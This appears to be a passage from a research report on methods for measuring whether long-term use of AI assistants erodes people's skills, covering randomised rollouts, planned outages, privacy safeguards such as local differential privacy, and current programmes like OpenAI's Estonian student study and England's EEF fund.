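An organisation that can't train everyone at once can introduce the assistant in a random order. A company with 30 offices, for example, could give it to ten randomly chosen offices in January, ten more in July and the last ten the following January. Just before the last group starts, the company can compare people with twelve months of use, six months and none. People in the same office resemble each other, so the trial needs more people than one that assigns individuals. With ten analysts in each office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the number of recruits per group rises from 286 to 415, a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. This would take more offices than the company has, so several companies would have to cooperate. But assigning whole offices makes people without the assistant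 less likely to borrow a colleague's.

Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) describes a trial in autumn 2025 in which the University of Maryland randomised instructors' access to a course chatbot. The trial covered 30 instructors and about 2,500 students. Students with access got lower final grades and spent less time on the course materials, and the effects were larger for those whose parents hadn't been to university. Only about 15% of the students with access used the chatbot. If it harmed only those who used it, the effect on them must have been nearly seven times the average effect across all students with access. Or the chatbot may have changed the courses for everyone, since the findings also suggest that students went to fewer office hours. Final grades can also include coursework that students did with other AI tools, so they are a poor substitute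 for an unassisted test.

Outages come closest to a surprise test of unassisted skill. The call-centre study used them, but the researchers couldn't choose when they happened. An employer could plan them by switching the assistant off for each person on a randomly chosen morning every month. This would be reasonable for people writing board reports, but reckless in an emergency department. Even a planned outage can reveal a loss of skill only if people's unassisted performance was measured before they had the tool, or if there is a comparison group that never had it.

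Scheduled AI-free periods are easier to justify because they may benefit the people taking part. The colonoscopy clinics that used AI only on some days had such periods by accident. A company could randomly assign analysts to write either one report in ten or one in three without the assistant. If both groups keep their skill, one in ten is probably enough. If the one-in-ten group's skill declines, the company will know that its analysts need more practice than that.

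### Trials, field studies and simulations

Mitchell and colleagues compare three sources of long-term data on how people use AI.

| Source | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Can identify causes and pair conversations with tests or surveys | People drop out, behave differently when observed, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field studies | Show natural use by large and varied populations | Can't establish causes, and companies hold most of the data |
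| Simulated users | Cheap, and expose nobody to harm | Become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal unfamiliar risks |

They conclude that researchers should combine the three. Simulations can contribute the least to studying skill loss, because a simulated user has no skill to lose. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a simulator that takes nine days to predict a 23% fall in junior engineers' unassisted skill, which would otherwise take about a year to observe. They accept that researchers would first need to check such a prediction against real people, so someone would still have to run the long study.

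Field studies become much more useful if they include some unassisted tests. Rismanchian and colleagues could study retention in ALEKS because some students took the placement test under supervision. An employer that already certifies its staff could do something similar by barring AI from the exam and saving the results.

Field records can also correct for unusually good behavior in a trial. An analyst who knows that researchers are reading her logs may delegate less than usual. If ordinary users of the same assistant ask for finished paragraphs twice as often as participants do, the trial probably underestimates the loss of skill.

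A single survey about the past isn't long-term data, even if it covers several years. In its 2026 survey, METR asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But they gave both estimates in 2026, so the rise may partly reflect how they remember the earlier year.

### Privacy, consent and who holds the data

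To connect the analyst's AI use with her test scores, researchers need to combine their own test records with her conversations, which the company that runs the assistant has. Her employer may have copies of both. Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies own most natural long-term data, and that people often reveal more in free text than they expected when they agreed to share it. An analyst's conversations could include confidential prices or complaints about her manager.

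Li and colleagues warn against using concern about gradual harms to justify unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, asking for consent, and limiting how long anyone keeps the data and who can see it. A study of skill can follow this advice more easily than a study of emotional dependence, because it doesn't need the text of every conversation. Software on the analyst's computer could label each request as a hint, an explanation or a finished answer, count the labels and delete the text.

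Researchers can also add noise to the labels themselves. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, which adds random errors to data before it leaves a person's device. For example, the software could check whether someone asked for a finished answer, then report the truth with a 75% chance and the opposite with a 25% chance. If 55% of reports say yes, the estimated true share is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.5, or 60%. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but researchers can still estimate the overall share. They need more data to reach the same precision.

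Meaningful consent is harder to obtain at work, because an analyst may not feel free to refuse a study that her employer supports. She also has good reason to worry that a falling score will affect her pay. An outside institution should therefore hold the individual scores and give the employer only averages for large groups. Participants should be able to see their own results when the study ends, since someone who has lost skill may want to practise.

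Researchers also depend on AI companies for usage logs, and sometimes for the assistant itself. Li and colleagues want independent researchers to have controlled access to evidence about repeated use. They also want companies to state which versions they tested, on whom and for how long. Researchers could avoid depending on the companies by asking users to donate their conversations, but people who volunteer may not be typical.

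### Programmes under way

The largest programme an AI company has announced involves students in Estonia. OpenAI developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and the SCALE Initiative, a research group at Stanford. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), the suite tracks how AI use affects persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving. OpenAI says a randomised trial to validate the suite is under way. On a separate page, OpenAI describes a study with Tartu and Stanford that will follow the learning outcomes of 20,000 students.

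If the researchers could give ChatGPT to a random half of those students, they could detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. But Estonia has already introduced an education version of ChatGPT across its public universities and secondary schools, so it may be hard to find comparable students who don't have it, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that problem. The researchers could still randomise the style of help, or use supervised exam results from before the introduction as a baseline. OpenAI's involvement gives them access to usage data that outsiders rarely get, but it also means the company selling the product is helping to design the measurements.

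OpenAI plans to use the suite in other countries too. Its programme for governments includes Greece, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, where deployments are to begin as research partnerships. According to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, the company has also started a research network that is meant to continue as new models come out. The network could help with the problem of models changing during a study if it keeps using the same tests.

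In England, the Education Endowment Foundation has opened a £2.5 million fund for several studies of how pupils use generative AI. Kenney, in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*, reports that the studies will examine whether pupils hand over recall, planning and drafting to AI, what they remember afterwards, and whether disadvantaged pupils fare differently. The foundation expects the first findings in 2027. Its chief executive says that research on learners under 16 has barely begun.

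Research on students is growing quickly. The SCALE Initiative's review of studies that can identify causes covered 20 papers in March 2026 and 52 in November, according to EdexLive. There seems to be no research programme of similar size on workers. An employer could start one with the next group of analysts it hires, by testing them before they get the assistant and randomly choosing who gets it first.
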